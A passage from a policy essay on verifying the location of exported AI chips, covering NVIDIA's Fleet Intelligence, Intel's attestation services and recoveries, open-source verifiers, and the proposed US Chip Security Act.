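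All of this is reasonable in a product for monitoring one's own equipment, since owners gain nothing by falsifying data that only they use. It becomes a weakness when others use the data to check the person who controls the settings. NVIDIA may plan a locked version for neoclouds, or a contract that forbids them to change the settings, but it has announced neither.

An operator still cannot fake a Blackwell GPU without a key extracted from a real chip, because it would have nothing to sign the report with. Daily attestation would therefore have helped in the Super Micro case, since a dummy server with a convincing sticker would have failed it. The smugglers could have forwarded each challenge to the real chip in China and passed its answer back, but they would have needed the buyer's cooperation every day, which is much harder to get than a convincing sticker.

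An operator can hide chips by not enrolling them. Suppose a cloud company receives 1,000 Blackwell GPUs, enrols 800 and sells 200 to a smuggler. Every record it sends to NVIDIA is true. Only someone who knows that 1,000 arrived will notice a problem, and NVIDIA has not said whether it will compare enrolled chips with shipments. A missing chip may also have an innocent explanation, such as a fault, a repair or a delay in installation. If honest operators usually had 3% of their GPUs out of service (an illustrative figure), 30 chips that weren't reporting in a fleet of 1,000 would look normal. Someone would have to visit the site to check whether the chips were there, which is a reason for NVIDIA to keep making visits.

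The service keeps data for 365 days by default, so an auditor who arrived two years after a diversion would find no data from that time. The customer can change this period. The customer can also download the inventory report as a CSV file, a plain table that anyone can edit, so an auditor would have reason to doubt that copy. BIS could avoid this problem by getting the data directly from NVIDIA, ideally with the GPUs' signed reports. NVIDIA has not said what data BIS will get.

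An outage of the service would not stop any GPU. By default, the agent retries a failed export at most three times, and each export contains only the last minute of health data, so a long outage would leave a gap in the record. The dashboard runs on NVIDIA GPU Cloud, the platform that had the six-day incident in September. If an outage caused a gap, NVIDIA would know, but BIS would have to ask NVIDIA to find out.

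### Megaspeed and the seller's interest

The new requirement covers companies like Megaspeed, a cloud operator based in Singapore. US authorities are investigating whether it smuggled advanced GPUs to China. Radar Digital's *Jensen Huang testifies in Congress and Nvidia strengthens chip controls* (2026) mentions documents showing $13.3 billion in Megaspeed contracts. Megaspeed says the reports about it lack verifiable evidence and has hired outside lawyers to investigate.

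If Fleet Intelligence had been compulsory earlier, NVIDIA would have been responsible for noticing that a customer this large could not account for its chips. Acting on this would have meant giving up revenue, possibly for years, on evidence that was ambiguous at first. Such a check can fail without any corruption, because a company that wants an innocent explanation for 30 GPUs that are not reporting will usually find one.

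At the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, Huang acknowledged that people were smuggling computers with NVIDIA chips into China, but maintained that the company had complied with export controls (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). He had planned to tell the committee that NVIDIA did not knowingly sell advanced chips to companies that diverted them (CBS News, *Read Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's opening statement to the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). Less than two months earlier, MIT Technology Review had asked NVIDIA whether Fleet Intelligence could prevent smuggling. NVIDIA replied with a statement that governments and media had found "insignificant diversion" of controlled products. Scott asked whether companies could be trusted with sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight".

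NVIDIA's statement that diversion is insignificant is a problem for a would-be inspector. Tavenner cites an estimate that the chips smuggled in two years would be enough for one or two of the most advanced AI supercomputers. NVIDIA may sincerely believe the true amount is lower, and it could be right, because the trade is hidden. But whoever reads the location data has to decide how hard to look, and NVIDIA has an interest in finding little smuggling.

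NVIDIA's board has set up a committee to oversee export controls. The company is still looking for a new chief compliance officer, who will report to both the chief executive and the board. Reporting to the board is useful because the chief executive is responsible for sales.

Giving the job to the government would not automatically remove NVIDIA's influence. The New York Times reported that an inquiry into Megaspeed by the Commerce Department, which includes BIS, stopped after NVIDIA became involved, according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026), which relays the claim from MIT Technology Review without confirming it. The Senate committee has authorised a subpoena for the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, if he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

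### "Potentially infeasible"

In March 2026, before NVIDIA required location checks, its trade association, the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), opposed the Chip Security Act and called the act's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsors the bill, gave a different account in an interview that MIT Technology Review published on 12 November 2026. According to a summary in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), Foster said NVIDIA's representatives had told him privately that the company could implement the measures. When technical safeguards came up, he said, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this", but they never put anything in writing. Foster also said he had not asked them why NVIDIA was not adopting the tools voluntarily.

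This account is Foster's memory of private conversations, and he wants the bill to pass. NVIDIA did not respond to the magazine's requests for comment. But his account fits what the company has said and done in public. NVIDIA told Reuters in 2025 that its software could indicate which country a chip is in, and it made that software compulsory for some customers 18 days after Foster's interview appeared.

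The two positions also conflict less than they seem to. The SIA represents many chipmakers, some of which may lack NVIDIA's attestation hardware, and a duty that one member can meet might be very difficult for another. "Untested" is also fair if it means that nobody has shown how Fleet Intelligence performs against a customer who is trying to cheat. It runs on more than 100,000 GPUs, but the customers using them had no reason to fool it.

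The claim that tracking is infeasible is harder to defend. According to MIT Technology Review, the bill as drafted would accept facility inspections, company statements or ping-based location checks. NVIDIA already inspects sites after shipment, so it could meet at least one version of the duty without new technology. The more plausible objection is that tracking would cost money and might put off foreign buyers. Legislators could have weighed that objection, but they could not easily check a claim of infeasibility from an industry that knows far more about its chips than they do.

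### The reply from the seller's side

There is still a serious case for letting NVIDIA check its customers' locations. It knows more about its customers than BIS does, including what they have ordered, which machines they run and when they ask for repairs. It can also require location checks in its sales contracts, which would bind a company in Kuala Lumpur without waiting for the US Congress or the Malaysian parliament to pass a law.

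Buyers seem willing to accept such terms if they get chips in return. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, a US reseller with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that his company would promise to implement Fleet Intelligence if that helped it win approval. He worried, though, about adding another layer of compliance for customers who had already been vetted. BIS decides who gets a licence, and NVIDIA has not said that running the tool will improve anyone's chances.

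Privacy is another argument for using NVIDIA as the checker. If NVIDIA collects the data and BIS sees only what an audit requires, the US government does not need to hold minute-by-minute records of how busy every foreign data centre is. Customers who already use the service have accepted that NVIDIA holds these records. However, this may not reassure foreign governments much. The press release that introduced the requirement also announced a global intelligence team at NVIDIA, with staff from government backgrounds, that will deal with the US intelligence and national security community. The release neither states nor rules out that the team will use Fleet Intelligence data, and a rule on this would place very little burden on NVIDIA.

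NVIDIA also has something to lose from smuggling. If diversion continues, Congress may close whole markets, which would cost far more than losing one customer. I find this the most persuasive argument for

 leaving the job with the seller, though the threat of a closed market is distant and shared among many people, while a sales target falls due this quarter.

The claim that the seller knows its customers is weaker. Either NVIDIA knew Megaspeed well and should have had early warning of whatever investigators are now looking into, or it did not, and its knowledge is less useful for enforcement than the argument assumes. NVIDIA may lack such knowledge partly because it often does not sell directly. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed bought chips from the server maker Super Micro, which in that case would have held many of the relevant records.

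### Who decides when a firm refuses

NVIDIA has announced no deadline for installing Fleet Intelligence and no penalty for refusing. It could probably put the most pressure on cloud companies by withholding its next generation of GPUs, though this would matter little to a company that already has all the chips it wants. NVIDIA says it cannot switch off a GPU remotely, so chips it has already delivered would keep running if a customer refused. It could revoke their certificates, but it has not tied revocation to Fleet Intelligence.

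The government has stronger options, and it has already used one against Megaspeed. On 24 November 2026 the Commerce Department put the company and several affiliates on its Entity List, so they need a US licence to buy sensitive products such as advanced GPUs. Most companies on the list also need a licence to buy lower-end graphics cards and high-bandwidth memory, but the department reportedly made Megaspeed's listing milder by leaving out that requirement (Deutscher 2026, *Congress scrutinizes Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia as Megaspeed restrictions raise questions*).

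A firm that fails a check is in a more awkward position than one that refuses. Its chips might be in China, or it might have a slow network route, a mislabelled compute zone or a rack of GPUs awaiting repair. Neither NVIDIA's announcement nor its manuals specify how many missed reports count as a failure, how long the firm has to explain them, or when NVIDIA must tell BIS. Until NVIDIA publishes such rules, its staff will decide case by case, and a customer that disagrees will have to argue with its own supplier. A company that NVIDIA stops supplying may never learn that a location check was the reason, whereas a company on the Entity List can apply to the government to be removed.

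## Intel's two models of verification

A customer who disputes NVIDIA's verdict has to take it up with NVIDIA. Intel's customers were once in the same position. Many Intel processors can run a program in an enclave, using a feature called Software Guard Extensions (SGX), and for years only Intel could check the reports these processors signed. Intel has since tried two alternatives. It first let others check the reports using data it publishes, and it now also sells a verification service that covers NVIDIA's GPUs. Intel did this for customers with confidential data, not export inspectors, but a regulator of AI chips would face many of the same problems.

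### Reports that only Intel could read

When a company wanted proof that its program was running in a genuine SGX enclave, the processor signed a report and encrypted it with Intel's public key. The company could not check the report itself, so it forwarded the report to Intel's free attestation service, which replied with a signed verdict. *OPERA* (Chen, Zhang and Lai, 2019) explains that every check went through this service.

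Intel made the signatures on its reports anonymous. It sorted processors of the same type and software version into groups of millions, and a signature proved only that it came from some processor in the group. Intel could see who was asking, which program they were checking and 64 bytes of data that the program had attached, but not which machine had produced the report. NVIDIA's OCSP service reveals almost the opposite, since a query about a device certificate identifies the chip. Anonymity suits a customer who worries about surveillance, but it would make the reports useless to an export inspector, who has to know which chip produced each one.

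Chen and colleagues proposed a way to stop Intel from seeing which users were checking which enclaves. Intel would verify an enclave with published code about once a day, and that enclave would then vouch for others, whose users would never contact Intel. The enclave would still need Intel's daily verification to vouch for others.

### Closing the service

Intel shut the service down on 2 April 2025, explaining that many of the processors that used it were no longer supported and that newer ones worked only with the replacement.

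Users had plenty of warning. Intel had released the replacement in December 2018, more than six years before the old service shut down. It left the old scheme out of its server processors from the third Xeon Scalable generation onwards, mainly because data-centre customers wanted, in Intel's words, "more control, relying less on Intel infrastructure". It limited access to the old service's test version from 29 September 2024, about six months before the shutdown, and promised periodic reminders in a notice on its forum.

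Switching to the replacement took considerable work, however. It uses a different kind of signature, so users had to fetch new certificates and either build a verifier or subscribe to one. It also needs Flexible Launch Control, a processor feature that lets the machine's owner, rather than Intel, decide which enclaves may start. In its June 2025 release, Gramine (2025), an open-source project for running ordinary programs in enclaves, dropped the old scheme and stopped supporting processors without that feature. Owners of those processors could still run Gramine by compiling it themselves and using a separate driver, but without the project's help.

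A processor that could produce only the old kind of report still ran, and its key was as secure as before. But no other verifier could take over, because the processor encrypted its reports so that only Intel could read them. The design by Chen and colleagues would also have stopped working, because it needed a verdict every day. NVIDIA's customers are better protected against this, because they can read a GPU's report themselves with the local verifier. A regulator could require that all governed chips allow this, which would be much easier to do before the chips are built than after a service closes.

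### Publishing data instead of verdicts

Intel's *An update on 3rd Party Attestation* (2018) introduced the replacement, Data Center Attestation Primitives, after large enterprises and service providers asked to run their own attestation. Intel publishes a certificate for each processor's key, lists of revoked certificates, and files showing which security updates count as current for each processor model. It also publishes the identity of the enclave that signs the reports.

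When a data centre installs its machines, it can download all of this through a single controlled internet connection and store it on site. Intel's *Orientation Guide* explains that a verifier can then check reports against the stored copies without contacting Intel. Anyone may act as the verifier, and Intel says the verifier defines the checks.

| Job | Intel's SGX service, until April 2025 | Published data, since 2018 |
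|---|---|---|
| Certifying keys | Intel | Intel |
| Publishing reference values | Intel for the processor, the developer for the program | Intel for the processor, the developer for the program |
| Keeping the revocation list | Intel | Intel, in lists that anyone can copy |
| Judging reports | Intel | Anyone |
| Acting on verdicts | Customer | Customer |

Again, only the judging moved to another party, as it does when an NVIDIA customer chooses the local verifier. Unlike NVIDIA, Intel does not learn from a revocation check which chip someone is verifying, because it publishes complete revocation lists. Intel does see who fetches the certificates, because that request requires a registered key.

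Intel signs everything, so whoever keeps the copies cannot forge them, but the copies go out of date. Kimura, of the company Datachain, asked on Intel's forum whether Intel would replace the certificate behind its status files before it expired on 21 May 2025. A moderator replied that Intel had issued a new one that day. If Intel stopped renewing these certificates, every strict verifier would eventually reject sound machines, even with saved copies.

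Intel has also changed how users download the data, again with long notice. In late 2022 it announced that it would close two old versions of the download service by 31 October 2025, according to *End of Life Reminder (Oct 31, 2025)*, a post by forum moderator Scott_R_Intel. Intel later moved the date to 30 April 2026, and then to 13 May, as Scott_R_Intel announced in *Intel SGX PCS API versions 2 and 3*. By comparison, NVIDIA changed the format in which clients send their keys ten days before a deadline.

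### Downgrading a whole processor family

An Intel processor reports a security version number for each part that its protection depends on, such as its firmware and its microcode, the built-in instructions that Intel can update. Intel raises a part's number when it repairs a serious flaw in it. For each processor model, Intel publishes a signed file listing the current numbers. When it publishes a new file after a flaw, every machine of that model without the repair drops from "UpToDate" to "OutOfDate", although nothing on the machine has changed. Intel calls this a trusted computing base recovery. Intel's *Trusted Computing Base Recovery Attestation* dates recovery number 21 to 10 February 2026.

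A downgrade is milder than a revocation, because the owner can install the update, fetch a new certificate and pass again. The owner can no longer do this once Intel ends support for the processor. From the first recovery after that date, no machine with that processor gets a positive result when checked against the newest files. Intel explains that this is because it no longer looks for flaws in the product. The owner has done nothing wrong and can't fix the problem. If NVIDIA applied the same rule, honest owners' ageing H100s would all start failing at the same time, and a smuggled H100 would be harder to spot among them.

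Intel phases in its new file by offering both an "early" and a "standard" version for 12 months. A verifier that doesn't specify a version gets the standard one, as Scott_R_Intel explains in *Intel Provisioning Certification Service (PCS) Changes*. Intel warns that an immediate downgrade could deny service to a large share of a relying party's users. A cloud company may need months to update thousands of machines, some of which must restart.

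Suppose a server in Malaysia had every update as of April 2025 but missed the one that Intel released that May. A verifier using the early file would have classed it as out of date from 13 May 2025, while one using the standard file would have classed it as up to date until 13 May 2026. Both verifiers would have been honest and relied on data that Intel had signed. If a regulator had required only that chips have "current firmware", operators and inspectors could therefore have disagreed for a year about whether the server complied.

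Until April 2025, some verifiers could not tell which version of the file they had. Beekman (2025) points out in *Act now* that Intel's root of trust authenticated several versions equally. This mattered little while the versions were at most six weeks apart, but Intel extended the gap to six months for a recovery in March 2024 and to 12 months for the next, in November. A cloud company could then leave its machines unrepaired and give the verifier an old file that showed them as current. Beekman's employer, Fortanix, sells verification and has an interest in making this sound urgent. But it raised the problem with Intel in September 2024, and Intel responded by publishing a signed list of the files' numbers. The list helps only if verifiers check the number, and nothing forces them to.

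Intel can also make a rule too strict by mistake. The early file of May 2025 required some machines to have a full update of the BIOS, the firmware that starts the computer. *Trusted Computing Base Recovery 19 Update*, by Scott_R_Intel, says a simpler microcode update should have been enough. Operators who had installed only the microcode update got a worse verdict than they should have, and Intel planned the first corrections for August. Verifiers using the standard file avoided the mistake because they receive new rules later, but that delay also leaves them exposed to old flaws.

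### What relying parties do with "out of date"

Intel expects relying parties to tolerate some failures. It says that a status other than "UpToDate" is fairly common after a recovery, and that a relying party may have to accept outdated machines, within limits, to stay in business. One of its sample policies accepts an outdated machine for seven months after the date of its last certified update level. Another accepts or refuses machines based on which security advisories apply to them. Intel also explains step by step how a data centre can create its own grace period by downloading the old file the day before the new one appears and using it until it expires.

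Intel postponed enforcing a set of 2022 updates through its old service, partly because partners pressed for more time and partly because the updates caused faults on some products, according to Sahira_Intel in *Change to Planned Attestation Service (EPID) Enforcement Date for recent microcode/software updates*. Since only Intel could verify reports in the old format, its decision set the grace period for everyone who relied on those reports. Relying parties that use the published data can set their own grace periods.

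Some have been much stricter than Intel. Secret Network, a blockchain, announced in *Upcoming Network Upgrades* that after an upgrade in early December it would ban processors past the end of their support, and it asked the people who run its machines to prepare newer ones.

Revoking individual chips also remains necessary, because researchers have extracted attestation keys from genuine processors, and anyone with such a key can sign false reports. After one such finding, Phala, which runs a confidential computing network, decided to shut down all its SGX machines and move to newer Intel and NVIDIA technology. Phala made this decision itself, even though the machines might still have passed checks against Intel's data.

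An export regulator could not copy either approach. If it treated "out of date" as a violation, it would accuse most of the honest operators who had not yet scheduled their updates. If it ignored the status, it would accept reports from machines with known security flaws. It would have to publish its own deadline for each update and create its own process for operators to request more time, because Intel's files show only which updates a machine lacks.

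### Intel as a verifier for NVIDIA's chips

In 2018 Intel said it did not intend to build a new service, but it now offers Intel Trust Authority, a commercial verifier for customers who don't want to run their own. The service checks Intel's own technology, including Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), which protects a whole virtual machine instead of a single program. It can also verify the NVIDIA GPUs attached to that machine.

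Software on the customer's machine collects one report from the processor and one from each GPU and sends them to Intel, with up to eight GPU reports per request. Intel checks the processor's report itself. By default, it forwards the GPU reports to NRAS, NVIDIA's hosted verifier. Intel then checks the signature on NVIDIA's verdict and copies the contents into a token that Intel signs.

If NVIDIA's service is down or too slow, Intel issues no token at all, even if the processor's report was sound. The nonce can also expire during a long delay, and the customer then has to start again. Intel recommends that the client software retry. If each service is again up 99.9% of the time, adding Intel's to NVIDIA's three raises the time without verdicts from about 26 hours a year to about 35, since 0.999⁴ ≈ 99.6%. A customer who only needs the GPU checked would then depend on both Intel and NVIDIA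 instead of NVIDIA alone.

Intel can instead judge the GPU's report itself, following NVIDIA's method, with a local verifier that doesn't call NRAS. The verifier still gets reference values and certificate status from NVIDIA, so Intel claims in its documentation only that it reduces dependence on NVIDIA at the time of the check. The verifier also appears to be NVIDIA's own software, since Intel calls it the "Nvidia Local Verifier" on the same page.

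### What the third party adds

Intel advertises Trust Authority as "objective, third-party verification". When the service verifies an Intel processor, Intel is a third party only in relation to the cloud company, because it also made the processor. Intel is a third party for NVIDIA GPUs, but by default it does not verify them itself.

Keeping the verifier separate from the cloud company is still valuable. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs*, by Patidar, Bindra and colleagues (2026), some of whom work at Intel, describes a network that rents out GPUs belonging to anonymous owners. The network's operator, Manifold Labs, gives each owner an encrypted virtual machine. A key server releases the key to the machine's disk only after Intel has confirmed that the machine started up in the expected state, so the disk stays locked if anyone has altered the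 start-up software.

The network then repeats the check about every 72 minutes, and a machine that fails gets no work. Owners want to pass because they cannot be paid otherwise. An export regulator has no such leverage over smugglers who run their own cluster. The design also binds each virtual machine to the internet address from which it first passed. This makes the machine harder to move elsewhere, but even an honest owner has to request a new virtual machine if the address changes for any reason.

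The example also shows how easily control can become centralized again. The network has many independent validators that collect reports, but they hold no keys to Intel's service, so they send the reports to Manifold's key server, which submits them to Intel. If Intel closed Manifold's account, none of the validators could complete a check.

A third party can also apply its own policy. Trust Authority adopts each new Intel status file as soon as it appears, whereas a customer who runs a verifier on Intel's default settings waits a year. Customers can add their own rules, for example to accept only machines updated since a certain date. For NVIDIA chips, these rules can be stricter than NVIDIA's own or can ignore a field that failed, but the rules work on fields whose contents come from NVIDIA. A regulator could therefore use them to set its own list of permitted driver versions, but not to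 detect that NVIDIA had certified a key for a chip that does not exist.

Patidar and colleagues list auditable evidence among Trust Authority's benefits. This evidence would be most useful to auditors if Intel kept the original GPU reports as well as the tokens.

NVIDIA still certifies keys, publishes reference values and maintains the revocation list, as it does under every arrangement so far. Trust Authority works as advertised for a cloud customer who fears only the cloud provider. It would do little for a ministry in Beijing or Riyadh that distrusts American law, because it adds Intel, a second American company subject to that law, to the chain.

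### Clouds and open-source verifiers

Cloud companies also run verifiers, which may be convenient for customers who already trust the cloud. This is the weakest arrangement for export control, because the company that has to prove where its chips are and what they run would be judging its own evidence. Customers on some clouds can use Intel Trust Authority instead.

Switching to a different verifier does not entirely remove the cloud company from the process. Microsoft's Azure wraps the processor's report in its own envelope, so a verifier needs extra code to open it. Sadri Sinaki and colleagues point out that the open-source verifier Trustee therefore treats Intel's and AMD's technologies on Azure as two further platforms, separate from the same technologies on an ordinary machine.

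Trustee and Veraison, both open-source projects, come closest to a verifier that nobody can take away. A government or an auditor can install either one on its own computers, read the code and change it, and no company can close it down. Both still need the chipmaker's certificates and reference values. They also need competent maintainers, since a flaw in a free verifier is as serious as one in a commercial verifier.

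*A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes* (2026) found such a flaw in how Veraison checks reports from trusted platform modules, small security chips found in ordinary computers. Veraison accepted a good report and rejected both a forged signature and a measurement that did not match the reference value. But it did not check whether a report answered the latest challenge, so it could accept an old report, which a nonce is meant to prevent. The study also tested a fix. Outsiders could find and repair the gap because Veraison's code is public. They could not do so with a hosted verifier whose owner keeps the code private.

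Many independent verifiers also share code by choice. Intel offers a free library for checking its processors' reports. For two recoveries, numbers 18 and 20, the library could leave security advisories out of its results. The pass or fail was still correct, but a policy that refused machines with a particular advisory could have accepted them. Intel fixed this in late 2025. In August 2026, Intel (2026) disclosed another flaw in the library, which could again return too little detail for a customer's security checks. Verifiers that use the same library would all make the same mistake at the same time, so their agreement would be little evidence that a result was right.

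### Evidence that brings its own checking code

TrustMee, the 2026 design by Sadri Sinaki and colleagues, addresses the risk that one vendor's faulty code can compromise a whole verifier. Every plug-in that Trustee or Veraison loads for another make of chip adds to that risk. Operators therefore have good reason to support only a few common platforms, and the makers of other chips end up writing their own verifiers.

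In TrustMee, the machine being checked sends its report together with the code for checking it, or a reference to that code. The verifier runs the code in a sandbox, which keeps the code from interfering with the rest of the program. The code reads the report and checks the signature and certificates. The verifier then applies its own policy to the results and signs a verdict that includes a fingerprint of the code and, if the code was signed, the signer's identity.

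The obvious attack is to send the verifier code that approves everything. The verifier would run it, but a sensible policy would reject the report because the code's fingerprint would not be on the verifier's list of accepted code. Somebody must therefore keep that list, a job similar to publishing reference values. The designers expect the chipmaker to write and sign the code in most cases, though a trusted outside project could do it, as one already does for AMD processors.

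Tests of the idea used code for Intel and AMD processors and for two kinds of software check. Once the code was loaded, sandboxed checks on Intel's processors took about as long as in ordinary Trustee, and those on AMD's took less than three milliseconds longer with fast cryptography.

With this design, unlike a hosted service, two foreign governments could compare fingerprints to confirm that they had used identical checking code. Any disagreement between their verdicts would then have to come from the evidence, the data or their policies. But TrustMee assumes that the accepted code is correct for its chip and that the chip's maker issues honest certificates. NVIDIA is the natural author of the code for its GPUs. Anyone else would have to work out what the measurements mean, and NVIDIA's own users have had to ask about that on its forum.

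## US proposals for a government or certified verifier

Intel and NVIDIA built their verifiers for customers who choose to check a machine, but some members of the US Congress want a check that foreign data centres could not refuse. Their main proposal, the Chip Security Act, would require exporters to use some method of verifying whether smugglers have diverted their AI chips. Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga, both Republicans, introduced it in May 2025 with bipartisan support. The bill does not settle who would do the verifying, which could be BIS, the chip designers or an outside company certified by BIS.

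### What the bill would require

The text that Congress is negotiating has changed several times. On 28 June 2026, Huizenga proposed adding a detailed version of the Act to the House's annual defence bill. Under Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce, who oversees BIS, would have to require every covered chip that goes abroad to have a "chip security mechanism". The mechanism would have to make it possible to verify reliably whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a country under a US arms embargo, or to another country that the Secretary names. The rule would cover AI chips for data centres, but not ordinary processors, network switches or any chip inside the United States.

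Despite its name, a chip security mechanism need not be part of the chip. The amendment accepts four kinds.

| Mechanism | Who does the checking | What the text leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Periodic on-site audits or inventories | Not specified | How often, and with how much warning |
| Periodic statements that all chips are accounted for | A company with US headquarters, its subsidiary, or another body that the Secretary considers reliable | What a reliable foreign body has to prove |
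| Ping-based location check | "A trusted landmark server" | Who runs the server and who decides to trust it |
| Anything else that gives significant confidence | Depends on the method | Nearly everything |

The statements in the second row, which the amendment calls "attestations", come from a company and involve no signed report from a chip. A US company that makes an attestation must also certify that it keeps continuous, secure control of the chips, including their repair and disposal. An American cloud company could therefore cover its own data centre in Malaysia without any pings, while a Malaysian competitor nearby might need inspectors or landmark servers. The Secretary may set different requirements for different regions and companies.

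The duty applies when a chip is exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. A GPU that a data centre installed in 2024 would fall outside it until someone moved or sold the chip. But a separate clause lets the Secretary verify the location and ownership of any covered chip that "has been exported", which seems to include older ones.

Huizenga's text also states that nothing in it directs the Secretary to require a kill switch, geofencing (which stops a chip working outside a permitted area) or physical changes to hardware. It does not ban the Secretary from requiring them, and another clause preserves whatever powers the Secretary has under other export control law.

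### What BIS would learn

The final rule "may include" a requirement that exporters tell BIS whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not gone to a forbidden destination. Exporters would first get a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism. The requirement would also cover evidence of tampering, including attempts to fake a location.

The original *Chip Security Act* (2025), as published by Rep. Huizenga's office, required licence holders to report promptly to BIS, but only if they obtained credible information about a diversion. The newer text lets the Secretary decide whether to require reports, but a chip's failure to respond could be enough to trigger one. If a landmark server in Singapore went down for longer than the permitted repair time, exporters might have to report every chip that depended on it. The chips would keep working, but BIS would receive many reports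 caused by a server fault.

The amendment would also let the Secretary keep a record of each covered chip's location and current end user, and require anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding or exporting the chips to supply information for it. IAPS recommends combining location checks with a central chip registry of this kind. A registry would expose a cloud company that enrols only some of its GPUs in a monitoring service, because BIS would know how many the company had received.

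An owner who disputes a verdict would have limited recourse, because the amendment applies a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that exempts export control decisions from the general federal law on challenging agencies in court. Another section it applies restricts disclosure of the information BIS collects, which protects companies' secrets but makes it harder for outsiders to find out how often the system is wrong. A company that broke the rules would face export control penalties, but the amendment does not mention revoking device certificates, so the company's chips would keep theirs unless the chipmaker withdrew them.

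### A slow timetable and a place in the defence bill

If the Act became law on 31 December 2026, the June text would produce these deadlines.

| Step | Time allowed | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce reports to Congress on possible mechanisms | 210 days | Late July 2027 |
| Commerce proposes regulations | 270 days | Late September 2027 |
| Final rule takes shape and exporters must have a mechanism | 1 year | End of 2027 |
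| First review of possible improvements | 2 years | End of 2028 |
| Commerce may require improved mechanisms | 2 more years | End of 2030 |

The original version allowed 180 days for the first requirement. A year is more realistic if regulators want a choice of methods, since Avellar and Grunewald chose their verification methods because exporters and BIS could implement them in about that time. But a chip exported next month could be obsolete before any improved mechanism reached it. The Secretary could waive the requirements if they unduly burdened US competitiveness and harmed national security, after giving Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification.

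Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects to the Act's long deadlines and to the word "periodic" in its audit clause. An operator who knows when inspectors are coming can move smuggled goods off the site or bring borrowed chips onto it. Rehman is a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, but the point about timing is sound, and BIS could address it by requiring randomly timed inspections in the regulations.

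The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in March 2026 by 42 votes to 0, according to The Lobby News' page on the *Chip Security Act*, which lists passage by both chambers as still pending. The bill's supporters have since tried to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress passes almost every year. In July, lawmakers moved to add three export control measures aimed at China to the defence bill, and Beijing denounced the move (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The House passed its version that month by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*).

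In November the Act was one of three chip security bills that senators were considering for their version of the defence bill, Newsroom America noted. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the chip measures for the first time. Politico called this a significant endorsement, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). As of 5 December 2026 the Act is not law, but it is more likely than before to become law within weeks. Its wording could still change, because the House and Senate have yet to publish the final text of the defence bill.

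### A process that companies control, or surveillance

Supporters describe the Act as a process that companies would control, in which an exporter would choose or accept a method, run it with its customers, and contact the government only when a chip failed a check. The June text allows this but does not guarantee it, because the Secretary could also build the full record of locations and end users. A foreign data centre could not know in advance which version would apply. If Congress wants the version supporters describe, it could limit the record to chips that fail a check.

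FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that backs the Act, cites a Financial Times report that smugglers took more than $1 billion of controlled NVIDIA chips into China in three months of 2025, and argues that BIS cannot keep up. Location checks would give the agency's few investigators a better idea of where to look.

Trade associations reply that the technology is untested and that companies should first validate it at global scale. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund calls this a Catch-22, because nobody can test a system at global scale without deploying it. It adds that NVIDIA has described software-based location checks as "technically feasible to develop" and that prototypes already run on H100 chips, which Dorsey (2026) also mentions in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*. These prototypes show that a chip can sign a reply fast enough to be useful, but they cannot show how well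 the method works against smugglers who have months to look for a way round it.

The Action Fund argues that a location check would add little surveillance because chips already transmit plenty of data about their temperature and power use. This is true for customers who choose to send such data to their supplier, but it is less reassuring to a foreign ministry whose country's data centres would send data because American law requires it. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), raises the question of whether such measures would preserve global trust in US technology, and whether technical controls can replace institutions that enforce the rules.

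Other critics doubt that knowing a chip's location is useful by itself. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* notes that a GPU in Singapore might be serving a US company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. Neither a location ping nor an inspection that only counts chips can distinguish these cases.

### Most alarms could be false

The number of false alarms depends heavily on how many chips have not been diverted. Suppose, for illustration, that BIS's system covers a million exported chips, of which smugglers have diverted 2%, or 20,000, and that it flags 90% of the diverted chips. Suppose it also wrongly flags 3% of the others because of repairs, slow networks or machines that are switched off. It would then flag 18,000 diverted chips and 29,400 others, so only 38% of the alarms would be correct.

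The repair period in Huizenga's text would greatly reduce false alarms. If a second check after a week cleared nine out of ten falsely flagged chips, 2,940 false alarms would remain and 86% of all alarms would be correct. The delay would give a smuggler an extra week, but that matters little when a diverted cluster may run for years. A regulator could reduce the work further by investigating alarms by site instead of by chip, since a single rack losing power sets off many alarms.

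Even then, a failed check would not prove smuggling, so the June text rightly treats a failure as something to report and investigate, and reserves penalties for proven violations.

### CSET's case for one system

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen in September 2026, is the most thorough assessment of who should run the checks. They judged each method on whether its result is verifiable, accurate, secure against cheating and repeatable. According to Tavenner, who interviewed Feldgoise about the work, they considered five types of method: physical inspections, inspections by mail, video inspections, inventory software and geolocation. Geolocation includes satellite positioning and estimating location from network connections, as well as pings.

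Only physical inspections and ping-based checks met all four criteria. All the others fell short on security, and some also on verifiability or accuracy. This is a reason not to rely only on inventory software like NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence, at least until NVIDIA shows that the GPU signs the reply that its servers time.

The researchers then simulated more than ten million scenarios, estimating the cost of each method and how many diverted chips it would find. Physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any scenario. The simulation depends on its designers' assumptions, but a result that holds in every scenario is unlikely to come from one wrong guess. CSET therefore prefers a centralised ping system, with inspectors to follow up the leads.

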